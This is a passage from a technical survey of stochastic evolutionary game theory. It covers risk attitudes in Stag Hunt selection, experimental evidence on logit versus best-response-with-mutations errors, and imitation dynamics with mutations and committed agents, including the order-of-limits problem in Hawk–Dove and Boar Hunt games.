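For β near zero, the adjusted payoff is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Agents with positive β like risk and those with negative β dislike it. At β = 0, the adjusted payoff equals the expected payoff. The agents apply BRM or the logit rule to these adjusted payoffs.

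In some two-strategy games, the payoff-dominant convention, which has the higher payoff, differs from the maximin convention, whose strategy has the better worst case. In the Stag Hunt, the payoff-dominant convention is stag and the maximin convention is hare. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in such games each rule has a critical value of β. In large populations with vanishing noise, agents with β above this value end up at the payoff-dominant convention, and agents with β below it end up at the maximin one.

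The critical values for h = 2 and s = 3 are easy to compute. Hare is worth 2 for certain, and stag is worth (1/β) log(1 − x + x·exp(3β)). The two are equal at

x* = (exp(2β) − 1)/(exp(3β) − 1).

BRM selects stag if x* is below one half. Setting x* = 1/2 and writing u = exp(β) gives u³ − 2u² + 1 = 0. Apart from u = 1, the only positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618, so the critical β is about 0.48. At that value, an agent is indifferent between a certain 2 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, even though the gamble's expected payoff is only 1.5. More generally, BRM selects stag in a Stag Hunt if agents prefer an even chance of s or nothing to a certain h. If s is 5, risk-neutral agents select stag, but those with β below about −0.16 are cautious enough to select hare.

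Under logit, the average over all states of stag's adjusted payoff must exceed 2. With s = 3 this requires

3/(1 − exp(−3β)) − 1/β > 2,

which holds for β above about 0.72. For β between 0.48 and 0.72, BRM therefore selects stag while logit selects hare, the reverse of their disagreement in the nonlinear Stag Hunt. Risk attitudes have made the adjusted payoffs nonlinear in x. Love of risk enlarges the stag basin, but hare is still ahead by 2 when nobody hunts stag, and stag by only 1 when everyone does. Logit takes these larger losses into account, and BRM does not.

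Risk attitudes make no difference if one convention is super-dominant, meaning that it is at least as good on both criteria and strictly better on one. For example, strategy A is super-dominant if it earns 4 against itself and 1 against strategy B, while B earns 2 against itself and 0 against A. Mohammadi and colleagues show that both rules then select the super-dominant convention at every β. The result extends to two separate populations with different payoffs and risk attitudes, although the general two-population case under logit remains open.

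They also simulated two populations of 100 agents that preferred different conventions, using BRM with η = 0.1 and 1,500 revisions per run. More runs ended near the first population's preferred convention when that population was more risk-seeking. Every run began from an even split, so the results show which convention forms first but do not measure the share of time spent near each convention in the long run.

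The theorems depend on agents judging each match as a separate gamble. If hunters met many partners between revisions and cared only about their average payoff, most of the risk would disappear, and selection would again be close to the risk-neutral case. Near the critical β, the population may have to be very large before the predicted convention is selected.

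## Laboratory evidence on how mistakes depend on payoffs

Blume asked how noise affects the selection of conventions. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Nax (2021), in *What noise matters?*, turn this into an empirical question about which assumptions describe people's behaviour. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, attribute the popularity of logit choice partly to its empirical plausibility.

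That reputation rests on three claims. The weakest is that mistakes become rarer as the payoff loss from them grows, which would rule out BRM. A stronger claim is that mistakes follow the logit formula, so their log odds fall linearly with the loss. The third, which many applications assume, is that η is the same across people, games and periods. Experiments support the first claim much better than the other two.

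In the main experiments, subjects play a coordination game for 150 or 200 rounds. Any choice other than the best response to the previous round counts as a deviation.

### Choosing colours on a ring

In 2016 Mäs and Nax analysed individual decisions from two experiments in Zurich with 260 subjects. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, describe the design and analyse group behaviour. Twenty subjects at a time occupied positions on a ring, each linked to four others, and chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. They earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus of one or three units for choosing their own preferred colour. Half preferred red and half blue. Subjects saw their neighbours' previous choices but did not know the network, their neighbours' preferences or the number of rounds.

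Subjects chose the best response 96 percent of the time and deviated less often when the payoff loss from deviating was larger. The fitted logit rule has 1/η = 1.5 per unit, with a standard error of 0.02, so η is about 0.67 units. The table gives the probability of a deviation under logit, best response with mutations (BRM) and probit choice. The BRM column uses the overall deviation rate, and the probit noise is set so that probit and logit give the same deviation probability at a payoff loss of 1.

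| Payoff lost | BRM | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.06% | 0.0003% |

The evidence against BRM is that the deviation rate fell as the loss grew. A positive estimate of 1/η alone does not rule it out, since people with a constant error rate also choose the better colour more often. Logit and probit differ mainly at losses of 3 or more, where both predict so few deviations that a few subjects with other motives could hide the difference. Mäs and Helbing give examples, including one subject who kept choosing a preferred colour against the best response, apparently to win the neighbours over.

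### Two groups with different preferences

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, obtained results less favourable to logit. They split 240 subjects in Hong Kong into 12 sessions of 20, each lasting 200 rounds. In their Language Game, everyone wants to coordinate, but two groups prefer different actions. Each subject chooses a or b and earns the average payoff from playing that action against the 19 others. In the first of three versions, the 11 members of group A earn 57 points if everyone chooses a and 43 if everyone chooses b. The nine members of group B earn 33 and 67. Subjects knew both groups' payoffs. After each round they learned how many people had chosen each action, but not which groups those people were in.

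Subjects deviated in 7.6 percent of decisions. Under logit, or any other rule that depends only on the payoff difference, adding a point to the best response's payoff has the same effect as taking a point from the other action's payoff. Lim and Neary estimated the two effects separately. Across all sessions, deviations became rarer as the best response's payoff rose, an effect that came mainly from the third version of the game. The payoff to the deviation had almost no effect. No session produced both effects with the signs that logit requires.

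However, these effects are hard to separate in this game because both payoffs depend on how many others choose a. When a is the best response for a group A subject in the first version, each additional a player raises a's payoff by 3 points and lowers b's by about 2.3. Only comparisons between groups or between best responses can distinguish the two effects, but subjects' reasons for deviating may also differ across groups and best responses.

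Deviations also came in runs, which is harder to reconcile with the standard model. Subjects who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent after a best response. Independent shocks at every revision would not produce such persistence unless repeated deviations happened to reduce payoffs only slightly. Some of the persistence may come from a few stubborn subjects. In exit surveys, subjects also said they sometimes deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state.

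The three versions of the game also distinguish the theories by their long-run predictions. In the table, "intentional" means that agents deviate only towards the action their group prefers.

| Version | BRM | Logit | Intentional | Where populations eventually settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all b | all b | all b | all b |
| 2 | all a | all a | all b | all a |
| 3 | all a | all b | all b | all a |

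BRM matches the outcomes in all three versions. But 200 rounds are too few to test a prediction about the very long run, and the outcomes may instead reflect where play began.

### Intentional mistakes

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, call a deviation intentional when the agent would gain from it if enough others did the same. A worker who holds out for a higher wage than is customary deviates intentionally, while one who accidentally asks for a lower wage does not. This motive is difficult to detect in games with two strategies, because a subject has only one possible deviation at a time.

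Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, gave subjects five contracts to choose from. They ran five sessions with 100 subjects in total, and in each session two populations of ten played for 200 periods, with random pairing across populations. A pair earned something only if both members chose the same contract, and contracts that paid one population more paid the other less. Subjects knew their own payoffs and how many members of the other population had chosen each contract in the previous period. They did not know the other population's payoffs, so they could not simply apply a familiar norm of fair division.

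More than 90 percent of choices were best responses, and 844 of the 1,012 deviations were intentional, meaning they were toward contracts that would be better for the subject's own population as conventions. At an established convention, every other contract earns nothing, so every deviation forgoes the same payoff, and both BRM and ordinary logit would spread deviations evenly across the other contracts. When the middle contract was the best response for one population, two of its four alternatives would have been better for that population as conventions. An even spread would therefore make half of the deviations intentional, but 94 percent were. In the other population, the share for the same contract was 41 percent, which does not differ significantly from half. Overall, the bias was strongest in the situations where subjects deviated most.

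Subjects also deviated more often when their best response paid less. Since deviating from an established convention forfeits the whole payoff, this is further evidence that costlier mistakes are rarer. It also means that those who earn little at a convention have two reasons to deviate, because they have less to lose and more to gain from a change.

Intentional mistakes matter for selection because they change who can end a convention. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three contracts, which give the row and column players payoffs of 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. If everyone uses the middle contract and any mistake is possible, a quarter of the row players can end the convention by switching to the first contract, because a column player would then expect 15 from either the first contract (60 × 1/4) or the middle one (20 × 3/4). But this switch is not an intentional mistake,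 since those row players would be asking for 5 instead of 12. If all mistakes are intentional, the move to the first contract must start with the column players, and row players follow only when 12/17 of the column players, or 71 percent, have switched.

Naidu and colleagues compare all transitions in this way and find that the middle contract is stochastically stable if all mistakes are equally likely, and the first contract if mistakes are intentional. When intentional mistakes are combined with logit, the selected contract changes again, and the rule falls outside the exponential class because some switches are possible in only one direction.

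### How well the logit formula fits

Hwang and colleagues regressed deviations on the payoff difference between the best and second-best strategies, with a separate constant for each subject and a time trend. In every session, deviations were significantly rarer when the difference was larger. An additional loss of 100 tokens reduced the odds of deviating by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

This response is too weak for the logit rule to explain why subjects deviated so seldom. Subjects earned about 100 tokens on average in paid rounds. With the slope from the first session, a logit agent who would lose 100 tokens by deviating chooses the best response only 1.5 times as often as each of the other four contracts, or about 27 percent of the time. Subjects chose it more than 90 percent of the time. The regression can fit both the weak response to payoffs and the rare deviations because it has separate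 constants, which the logit rule lacks. These subjects seem to have responded strongly to which strategy was best and more weakly to how much better it was, a mixture of BRM and payoff-dependent mistakes.

These data do not settle the comparison between logit and probit. Lim and Neary estimate a probit regression and report qualitatively the same results from a logit one. Neither regression tests the corresponding choice rule, because both include the same additional variables for past deviations, time and group.

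Behavior that looks like a noisy best response may also come from a different rule. In a set of prisoner's dilemma experiments, subjects cooperated 37 percent of the time on average, although defecting always pays more. Payoff-dependent errors can explain this rate if the noise level is tuned. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) explains it with agents who try each action two or three times and keep the one that did better. That model has no noise parameter to adjust once the number of trials is fixed.

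A subject who responds perfectly to a mistaken belief about what others will do may also appear to make a mistake. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, address this by recording both actions and stated beliefs in a family of two-player games. The benchmark used to identify mistakes can also be wrong. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that their subjects did not follow a pure myopic best-reply rule.

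### Whether η is stable

In the contract experiment, the odds of a deviation at a given payoff difference fell by 40 to 90 percent over 100 periods, depending on the session, whereas a constant η would have kept them the same. Lim and Neary also found fewer deviations over time, and interpret this as subjects learning to control their behaviour. A stationary distribution based on the average noise in a session may therefore not describe how subjects behave by the end of it.

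Subjects also differ in how often they deviate. In one contract session, nine of the 20 subjects either always best responded or always deviated in about 100 decisions each, so the regression could not include them. If everyone deviated independently at the experiment's average rate of about 7 percent, a given subject would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of making no deviations in 100 decisions. The pooled choices of subjects who differ in this way need not follow the logit formula, just as the choices of a single agent whose noise level varies need not.

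According to *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024), McKelvey and Palfrey found that logit equilibrium predicted behaviour in various experiments better than Nash equilibrium did, but the best-fitting value of the parameter η varied between experiments. An analyst who refits η to each experiment can therefore describe behaviour well but still be unable to predict it in a new game.

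*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) tests a reason for such variation. In its model, players use limited cognitive resources efficiently, so their precision depends on the range of games they expect to face. As predicted, subjects coordinated more often when the researchers drew payoffs from a narrower distribution. This result fits rational inattention better than a fixed η for each person. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise.

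Randomness need not reflect limited attention. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeatedly offered subjects the same pairs of lotteries and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained why their choices changed. Subjects randomized more systematically when salient features of the lotteries conflicted. These were individual decisions, so the result may not carry over to games.

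### Laboratory error rates and vanishing noise

The main objection to using these experiments in equilibrium selection is that the selection theorems concern the limit as mistakes vanish, and behaviour at one noise level does not determine that limit. Subjects in the experiments deviated in roughly 4 to 8 percent of decisions. Suppose that on the ring, half a percent of choices were slips unrelated to payoffs, and the rest followed the fitted logit rule. The slips would hardly change how often subjects made deviations with a loss of 1, but they would make deviations with a loss of 5 about ten times as frequent. If these slips persisted while other mistakes became rarer, BRM would be a better guide to long-run selection than logit.

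Laboratory experiments are also too short to observe long-run behavior. Hwang and colleagues estimate that leaving one of their conventions usually takes at least six simultaneous deviations in a population of ten. At a deviation rate of 10 percent, that happens less than once in 6,000 periods. The contracts on which their five sessions settled are therefore not evidence of which contract is stochastically stable.

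One reply is to test predictions at the noise level people show, rather than in the limit of vanishing noise. Mäs and Helbing did this by simulating groups with their fitted logit rule. In the first experiment, each subject had two neighbours who preferred the same colour as the subject and two who preferred the other. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, exact best responders never change. With a bonus of 1, two deviations can start a cascade, because a subject who prefers blue but has three red neighbours earns 3 from red and only 2 from blue. With a bonus of 3, the subject would earn 4 from blue, so the cascade stops.

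The simulations predicted that groups would coordinate on one colour with the small bonus and stay divided with the large one. All six groups, three for each bonus, behaved as predicted. This supports noisy best response over exact best response but does little to distinguish logit from BRM, since a constant error rate could start the same cascades.

In the second experiment, each subject's neighbours all preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches, and the best response to the previous round is to switch. When everyone switches, they again fail to match, so best responders keep alternating. With a bonus of 1, the fitted logit rule predicts that this continues for the whole session, but all three groups quickly coordinated on one colour. With a bonus of 3, four further groups alternated only briefly. Changing the noise level did not correct the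 predictions. Subjects could see that their neighbours kept switching, so they stopped expecting the next round to repeat the previous one.

Lim and Neary's populations moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session and 27 times in one, which gives the fixed-noise approach some support. But people can react to deviations differently from how the theory assumes. Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, found that experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk dominated. The subjects' reactions when someone left an established equilibrium also gave reason to doubt that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

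## Imitation, mutation and the order of limits

Protocols with full support lead to a unique long-run prediction because agents can always switch to a strategy that nobody plays, which they never do under pure imitation.

If agents sometimes copy people who earn less than they do, chance eventually leaves a finite population with a single strategy, even in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Imitation alone cannot move the population out of such a state, so any probability distribution over these single-strategy states is stationary. Which one the population reaches depends on where it started and on chance, and reaching it may take a very long time. *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* proves that in potential games, imitators who can meet anyone in the population approach the evolutionarily stable states, which resist small invasions, and stay close to them for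 a long time.

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) restores a unique prediction by adding mutations, in which an agent who is about to copy someone occasionally picks a strategy at random instead. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) adds agents who never switch, so there is always someone to copy. The choice between these methods matters because, with mutations, the prediction can depend on whether one first lets the mutation rate go to zero or the population grow.

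### A Hawk–Dove game

Sandholm illustrates the problem with a game in which agents do best by differing from their opponents. Two agents who choose the same strategy earn 1 each. If they choose different strategies, the one playing 0 earns 2 and the one playing 1 earns 3. With a share x playing strategy 1, the payoffs are

F_0(x) = 1 + x and F_1(x) = 3 − 2x.

They are equal at x = 2/3, the only equilibrium. Agents imitate success and mutate at rate ε, so that ρ_01 = xF_1 + ε and ρ_10 = (1 − x)F_0 + ε. The mean dynamic is

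dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x) + ε(1 − 2x).

For any positive ε it has a single rest point, to which it converges from every starting state. This point is 0.630 at ε = 0.1 and tends to 2/3 as ε falls. The table describes the stationary distributions Sandholm computed.

| N | ε | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | widely spread around 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | close to 0.63 |
| 100 | 10^(−5) | mostly around 0.68, but 0.046 at x = 1 |
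| 100 | 10^(−7) | 0.829 at x = 1 |

If N grows first and ε then goes to zero, all the weight ends up at the equilibrium, x = 2/3. If ε goes to zero first, all the weight ends up at x = 1, however large N then becomes. An agent who switched to strategy 0 there would earn about twice as much, so this state is far from an equilibrium.

The population can leave x = 1 only through a mutation, which happens at rate Nε. With 100 agents and ε = 10^(−7), that is once in 100,000 units of time, although each agent revises about once or twice per unit. The population can reach x = 1 from the mixed equilibrium without any mutations, through a long, improbable run of imitations against the drift. Lowering ε therefore makes exits from x = 1 rarer but hardly changes how often the population arrives there. In the table, dividing ε by 100 multiplies the odds of finding the population at x = 1 by 100, from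 0.048 to 4.8.

Noisy best responders can leave x = 1 without making a mistake, because strategy 0 is the best response there. This is why Sandholm could prove that the two orders of limits agree for them.

### The function that governs imitation

The birth-and-death formula shows how large the effect is. Under imitation, an upward step requires a 0 player to meet a 1 player, and a downward step requires a 1 player to meet a 0 player. These meetings are about equally frequent, so away from the ends of the grid the weights depend mainly on the ratio of the copying rates, r_01/r_10. Multiplying the ratios, taking logarithms and dividing by N leads to

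J(x) = ∫_0^x log[r_01(F(y))/r_10(F(y))] dy.

If agents are more likely to copy a better strategy than a worse one, J rises whenever agents move to the better strategy, as the ordinal potential I did for noisy best response. Unlike I, J involves no vanishing noise level, so a growing population is enough to concentrate the weight even if copying remains very imprecise. For an imitative exponential protocol, the logarithm is (F_1 − F_0)/η and J is f/η, which agrees with the exact distribution for potential games with any number of strategies.

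Sandholm proves that with mutations and no committed agents, the large population double limit gives

(1/N) log μ(x) → J(x) − max J.

In the small noise double limit, only the two unanimous states keep any weight, and

(1/N) log[μ(1)/μ(0)] → J(1).

In the Hawk–Dove game, J is 0 at x = 0, about 0.371 at the equilibrium x = 2/3 and about 0.262 at x = 1. Since J(1) is positive, vanishing mutation selects x = 1 over x = 0, and for 100 agents the ratio of their weights is about 2 × 10^11. The difference in J of 0.109 between the equilibrium and x = 1 determines how rare mutations must be for the population to spend most of its time at x = 1. An approximation to the birth-and-death formula gives the mutation rate at which x = 1 has half the weight.

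| N | ε at which x = 1 has half of the weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10^(−7) |
| 200 | 6 × 10^(−12) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^(−50) |

If ε shrinks while N grows, the outcome therefore depends on whether ε falls faster than e^(−0.109N). Sandholm cites a manuscript in which Fudenberg and Hojman study such simultaneous limits and also find that the selected state depends on the relative rates.

### Which limit suits which application

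Binmore and Samuelson see no obvious principle for choosing which of the two limits to take first. When the order matters, they let N grow first, because otherwise the population can get stuck after a strategy dies out by accident. Sandholm credits a later version of their article with a more substantial reason, that people experiment and make mistakes too often for the limit of vanishing mutation to describe an economy.

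Sandholm is less consistent about biology. The 2012 paper suggests that vanishing mutation may be the better limit there, since genetic mutations may be exceptional events, but the lecture notes call the choice unclear. The table supports the more cautious view, because in a population of 1,000 playing this game, no plausible mutation rate, genetic or otherwise, is low enough to make x = 1 the usual state. The small noise prediction holds only in small populations or in games without a mixed equilibrium that keeps the population near it.

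Binmore and Samuelson prove that in coordination games, where both unanimous states are strict equilibria, the two orders of limits select the same equilibrium. J is then highest at one of the two ends, and the selection in both limits depends on whether J(1) or J(0) is larger.

### Computing the small-mutation limit

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) shows that vanishing mutation makes μ easier to compute. When mutations are rare enough, the population settles on a single strategy before the next mutation arrives, so one can ignore almost the whole grid and follow only the moves between unanimous states. The rate of moving from "all i" to "all j" is the relative frequency of mutations from i to j times the probability that a single j player in a population of i players eventually takes over. With K strategies, these rates define a Markov chain with only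 K states, and its stationary distribution is the limit of μ as ε goes to zero with N fixed.

In the Hawk–Dove game with 100 agents, a single player using strategy 1 among players using strategy 0 takes over with probability about 2/3. It starts with three times the payoff of the others, and if its strategy survives the first few steps, the population moves to the mixed equilibrium and eventually drifts to x = 1. A single player using strategy 0 among players using strategy 1 takes over with probability about 4 × 10^(−12). Its strategy also has a good chance of spreading at first, but from the mixed equilibrium the population almost always drifts back to x = 1.

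The method requires that a single mutation can overturn a convention, so it does not apply to best response with mutations in a large coordination game, where many agents must err before anyone wants to follow them. Relative mutation rates also matter because one mutation can be enough. Fudenberg and Imhof give a three-strategy coordination game in which the second strategy has 6 percent of the weight when N is 10 and all mutations are equally likely. If players of that strategy mutate only a hundredth as often, its weight rises to 87 percent. When N is 50, the same change raises its weight from almost zero to 0.4 percent, because the takeover probabilities differ by much more than a factor of 100.

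Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, take the mutation rate to zero before letting the population size N grow. A mutant with a dominant strategy keeps a fixed chance of taking over as N grows. Between two strict equilibria, takeovers in both directions become exponentially rare, and between two strategies that always earn the same, a mutant takes over with probability of about 1/N. The selected strategy is the convention that can be reached from all the others by the set of moves whose probabilities have the smallest total rate of exponential decay.

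Their application is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four strategies: always cooperate; always defect; tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move; and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates at first and afterwards only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If the expected number of rounds is fixed, defection is selected as N grows. The three cooperative strategies all earn the same against each other, so the population drifts among them, and once everyone cooperates unconditionally, a single defector can take over easily. A population of defectors changes only if enough tit-for-tat players appear by chance, but a few are enough when there are many rounds. The population then spends most of its time on tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift over a range of intermediate population sizes, and this range can be made as wide as one likes by adding rounds. The large-N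 prediction of defection is correct but may be irrelevant to a population of realistic size.

### Committed agents

Sandholm motivates committed agents by people for whom a game is too unimportant, or who are too busy, to reconsider their strategy. Let c_0 and c_1 be the numbers committed to each strategy, both at least one, and let x describe only the N ordinary agents. Without any mutations, the stationary distribution is

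μ(x)/μ(0) = ∏_{j=1}^{Nx} [(N − j + 1)/(N − j + c_0)] · [(j + c_1 − 1)/j] · [r_01/r_10],

where r_01 applies at the state (j − 1)/N and r_10 at j/N. The first two brackets equal one if there is one committed agent per strategy, and otherwise they change relative weights by at most a power of N. Hence

(1/N) log μ(x) → J(x) − max J.

Sandholm proves that if agents also mutate, both double limits give this same result. When ε vanishes first, the process approaches the one with committed agents alone, which can leave every state even without mutations. When N grows first, mutations dominate the effect of a fixed number of committed agents, and the earlier large-population result applies. Adding committed agents therefore makes the two orders of limits agree on the large-population result.

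In the Hawk–Dove game, one committed 0 player is enough to keep the population from getting stuck at x = 1. Each of the 100 ordinary agents rarely meets this player but copies them at a high rate, so someone switches about twice per unit of time. The weight on x = 1 is then about one in a million.

The theorem requires copying rates that stay above some positive number. Pairwise proportional imitation fails this condition, since its agents never copy anyone who earns less. At a strict equilibrium, they would ignore a committed agent who plays the other strategy, and the population would stay where it is.

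Sandholm conjectures that the two limits also agree when there are three or more strategies, but has not proved this for a fixed number of committed agents. The proof is difficult near the unanimous states, which are still rest points of the mean dynamic. As N grows, meeting a committed agent becomes so unlikely that all switching probabilities there tend to zero, and the usual estimates of rare transitions no longer apply. With two strategies, the explicit formula can be used instead of these estimates.

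### When committed agents are a fixed share

A few committed agents in a large population only keep strategies available. If their numbers grow with the population, they also influence which state it favours. Let there be Nγ_0 and Nγ_1 agents committed to the two strategies. Sandholm shows that J must then be replaced by

J(x) + ∫_0^x log[(y + γ_1)(1 − y) / (y(1 − y + γ_0))] dy.

The added integral peaks at x = γ_1/(γ_0 + γ_1), the share of committed agents who play strategy 1, so it pulls ordinary agents towards the committed agents' mix. (The paper's text mistakenly puts γ_0 in the numerator.) If each committed group is a tenth as large as the ordinary population, the most likely state in the Hawk–Dove game moves from 0.67 to about 0.62.

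When γ_0 and γ_1 are equal and very large, the added integral is approximately the entropy of the population state. Imitators then nearly always meet committed agents, half of whom play each strategy, so imitating is much like drawing a candidate from a list. For an imitative exponential protocol, J plus entropy equals 1/η times the sum of the potential and η times entropy, so the population concentrates where it would if agents chose strategies directly. Between the two extremes, the number of committed agents determines how closely imitation resembles direct choice.

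### Same mean dynamic, different conventions

Imitation of success and imitation driven by dissatisfaction both lead to the replicator dynamic, but they can select different equilibria. Sandholm's *Online Appendix to "Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents"* (2012) demonstrates this with a game called Boar Hunt. Hunting hare always pays 2. Hunting boar pays 3 if the partner does the same and 1 otherwise. With a share x hunting boar,

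F_0(x) = 2 and F_1(x) = 1 + 2x.

The mixed equilibrium is at x = 1/2, so neither strategy is risk dominant, but everyone is better off at the boar convention. Let success imitators use a baseline of 0 and dissatisfied agents an aspiration level of 4.

| Rule | r from hare to boar | r from boar to hare | J(1) | Selected convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of success | 1 + 2x | 2 | −0.045 | hare |
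| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 2 | 3 − 2x | +0.045 | boar |

In both rows the difference between the two rates is 2x − 1, which is why the mean dynamics agree. For success imitators,

J(1) = ∫_0^1 log[(1 + 2y)/2] dy = (3/2) log 3 − log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.045,

and the value for dissatisfied agents has the same size and the opposite sign. With 100 ordinary agents and one committed agent per strategy, success imitators are all on hare about 160 times as often as they are all on boar. For dissatisfied agents the odds are reversed. With 1,000 agents the ratio is about 8 × 10^19.

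The reason is that the logarithm is concave. At two states the same distance t below and above the even split, imitation of success gives ratios r_01/r_10 of 1 − t and 1 + t. These average to one, but stationary weights depend on their product, 1 − t², so each such pair of steps shifts the long-run weight slightly towards hare. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the ratios are 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 − t). Their product exceeds one, so the weight shifts towards boar.

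By Jensen's inequality, the average logarithm of a varying rate is lower than the logarithm of the average rate. Only boar's payoff varies across states. Success imitators respond to the payoff of the strategy they might adopt, so their rate of switching to boar varies, which makes the hare convention harder to leave. Dissatisfied agents respond to their own payoff, so their rate of giving up boar varies instead.

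The tilt also outweighs small differences in risk dominance. Raising boar's payoff by 0.05 at every state makes boar risk dominant, but success imitators still select hare. Lowering it by 0.05 instead makes hare risk dominant, but dissatisfied agents still select boar. The noisy best response rules considered earlier always select the risk-dominant strategy when payoffs are linear. Those rules depend only on payoff differences, whereas the ratios here also depend on payoff levels.

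Binmore and Samuelson had found the same tendency in a broader model of dissatisfaction. Their agents add a random shock to their payoff, abandon their strategy if the total falls below an aspiration level, and then copy someone at random. In one example, X players abandon their strategy with probability 0 against other X players and 0.75 against Y players, while Y players abandon theirs with probability 0.25 against X players and 0.5 against other Y players. Averaged over all states, the probability of abandonment is 0.375 for both strategies, but the X convention, where nobody is dissatisfied, is favoured by a factor of about (4/3)^N. Maruta's model, in which agents do not imitate, similarly favours the payoff-dominant convention when agents attend to their own payoff and the safe one when they attend to the alternative's payoff.

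The weight the Boar Hunt result deserves depends on constants that are hard to observe. With a baseline of −10 instead of 0, success imitators still favour hare, but J(1) is only about −0.001, and even with 1,000 agents the odds are little better than three to one. Committed agents can also reverse the selection. If the baseline is 0 and the agents committed to hare amount to 1 percent of the ordinary population, a large population still settles near the hare convention when those committed to boar amount to 2 percent, but near the boar convention when they amount to 3 percent.

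### Why exponential rules produce a tie

For every imitative exponential rule, the two conventions in Boar Hunt are tied:

J(1) = (1/η) ∫_0^1 (F_1(y) − F_0(y)) dy = (1/η) ∫_0^1 (2y − 1) dy = 0.

Under the exponential versions of the two imitation rules, agents copy at rates proportional to exp(π_j/η) and exp(−π_i/η), respectively. The logarithms of these rates are linear in payoffs, so the logarithm's concavity has no effect. At the two states a distance t from the even split, the ratios r_01/r_10 are exp(−2t/η) and exp(2t/η), and their product is one. Adding a constant to all payoffs leaves these ratios unchanged.

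The tie is exact even in a finite population if agents use clever payoffs, nobody meets themselves and each strategy has one committed agent. The potential is then the same at both conventions, so the two conventions have equal weight for every N and η. Raising boar's payoff slightly at every state makes all imitative exponential rules select boar, and lowering it slightly makes them all select hare.

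## Games with three or more strategies and games without a potential

The exact long-run distributions, including the tie in Boar Hunt, depend on detailed balance. With three or more strategies, detailed balance usually requires a potential, and without a potential the stationary distribution μ has no simple formula.

In games without a potential, two exponential protocols with the same ratios r_ij/r_ji can also have different stationary distributions μ. Suppose that in the long run a population moves from state x to state y more often than from y to x. Doubling both transition rates would double this net flow, so arrivals and departures at y would no longer balance, and μ would have to change. In a potential game the net flow is zero, so the frictions d_ij do not affect μ.

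### Trees in place of detailed balance

An exact expression for μ still exists for any irreducible Markov chain. A tree rooted at x is a set of arrows, one leaving every state except x, that leads from each state to x. The Markov chain tree theorem gives

μ(x) = (1/K) Σ_T ∏_{(y→z) in T} P_yz,

where the sum runs over all trees T rooted at x and K makes the weights sum to one. With three states, each root has three trees. Ten agents with three strategies already have 66 states and far too many trees to list.

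The sum over trees simplifies as the noise level η approaches zero. A step that requires a mistake has probability of roughly exp(−c/η), where c is the mistake's unlikelihood, so the product of the probabilities in a tree is roughly exp(−C/η), where C is the sum of the unlikelihoods of its steps. As η falls, the tree with the smallest C at each root dominates the sum, and the stationary distribution concentrates on the state whose smallest C is lowest. In a coordination game, best responses have zero unlikelihood and lead from any state to some convention, so it is enough to compare trees whose arrows run between conventions. The unlikelihood of an arrow is the smallest total unlikelihood of any path from the first convention to the second.

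With many agents, finding the cheapest path on the grid is a hard computation. Sandholm and Staudigl therefore let N grow after η has gone to zero, and prove that the cost per agent converges to the cost of a continuous path φ through the simplex,

c(φ) = ∫ Σ_j [dφ_j/dt]_+ Υ_j(F(φ_t)) dt.

Here Υ_j is the unlikelihood of strategy j, which under logit is the best current payoff minus the payoff to j. Only strategies that gain agents contribute to a path's cost, and the cost does not depend on the speed of travel. The proof has to account for the limited directions in which a finite population can move. If strategies 2 and 3 are to grow at equal rates, for example, agents have to switch to them alternately. The cost of such a path converges as N grows, even though its direction does not.

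The theorem requires Υ to be continuous, which excludes best response with mutations (BRM). For BRM, one can instead count the agents who have to err, as Kandori and Rob did in the 1990s.

When payoffs come from random matching, the cost of moving along an edge of the simplex is easy to compute under the logit rule. Let A_ij be the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. The first agent to leave convention i for j loses A_ii − A_ji. The loss falls linearly as more agents switch, reaching zero at the mixed equilibrium of the two strategies. The cost is the area under this line, which is half the first loss times the share of agents who must switch to reach that equilibrium.

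### Potential and skew

Sandholm and Staudigl solve the problem completely for logit in a class of three-strategy coordination games. Each game has an equilibrium in which all three strategies are used. Each also has the marginal bandwagon property, which means that when opponents switch to strategy i from any other strategy, the payoff to i rises relative to the payoffs of both alternatives.

Within this class, the form of the solution depends on a number called the skew,

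Q = A_12 − A_13 + A_23 − A_21 + A_31 − A_32.

A game has a potential exactly when Q is zero. In *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, II*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) interpret Q as the combined payoff effect of a trip around the three corners of the simplex.

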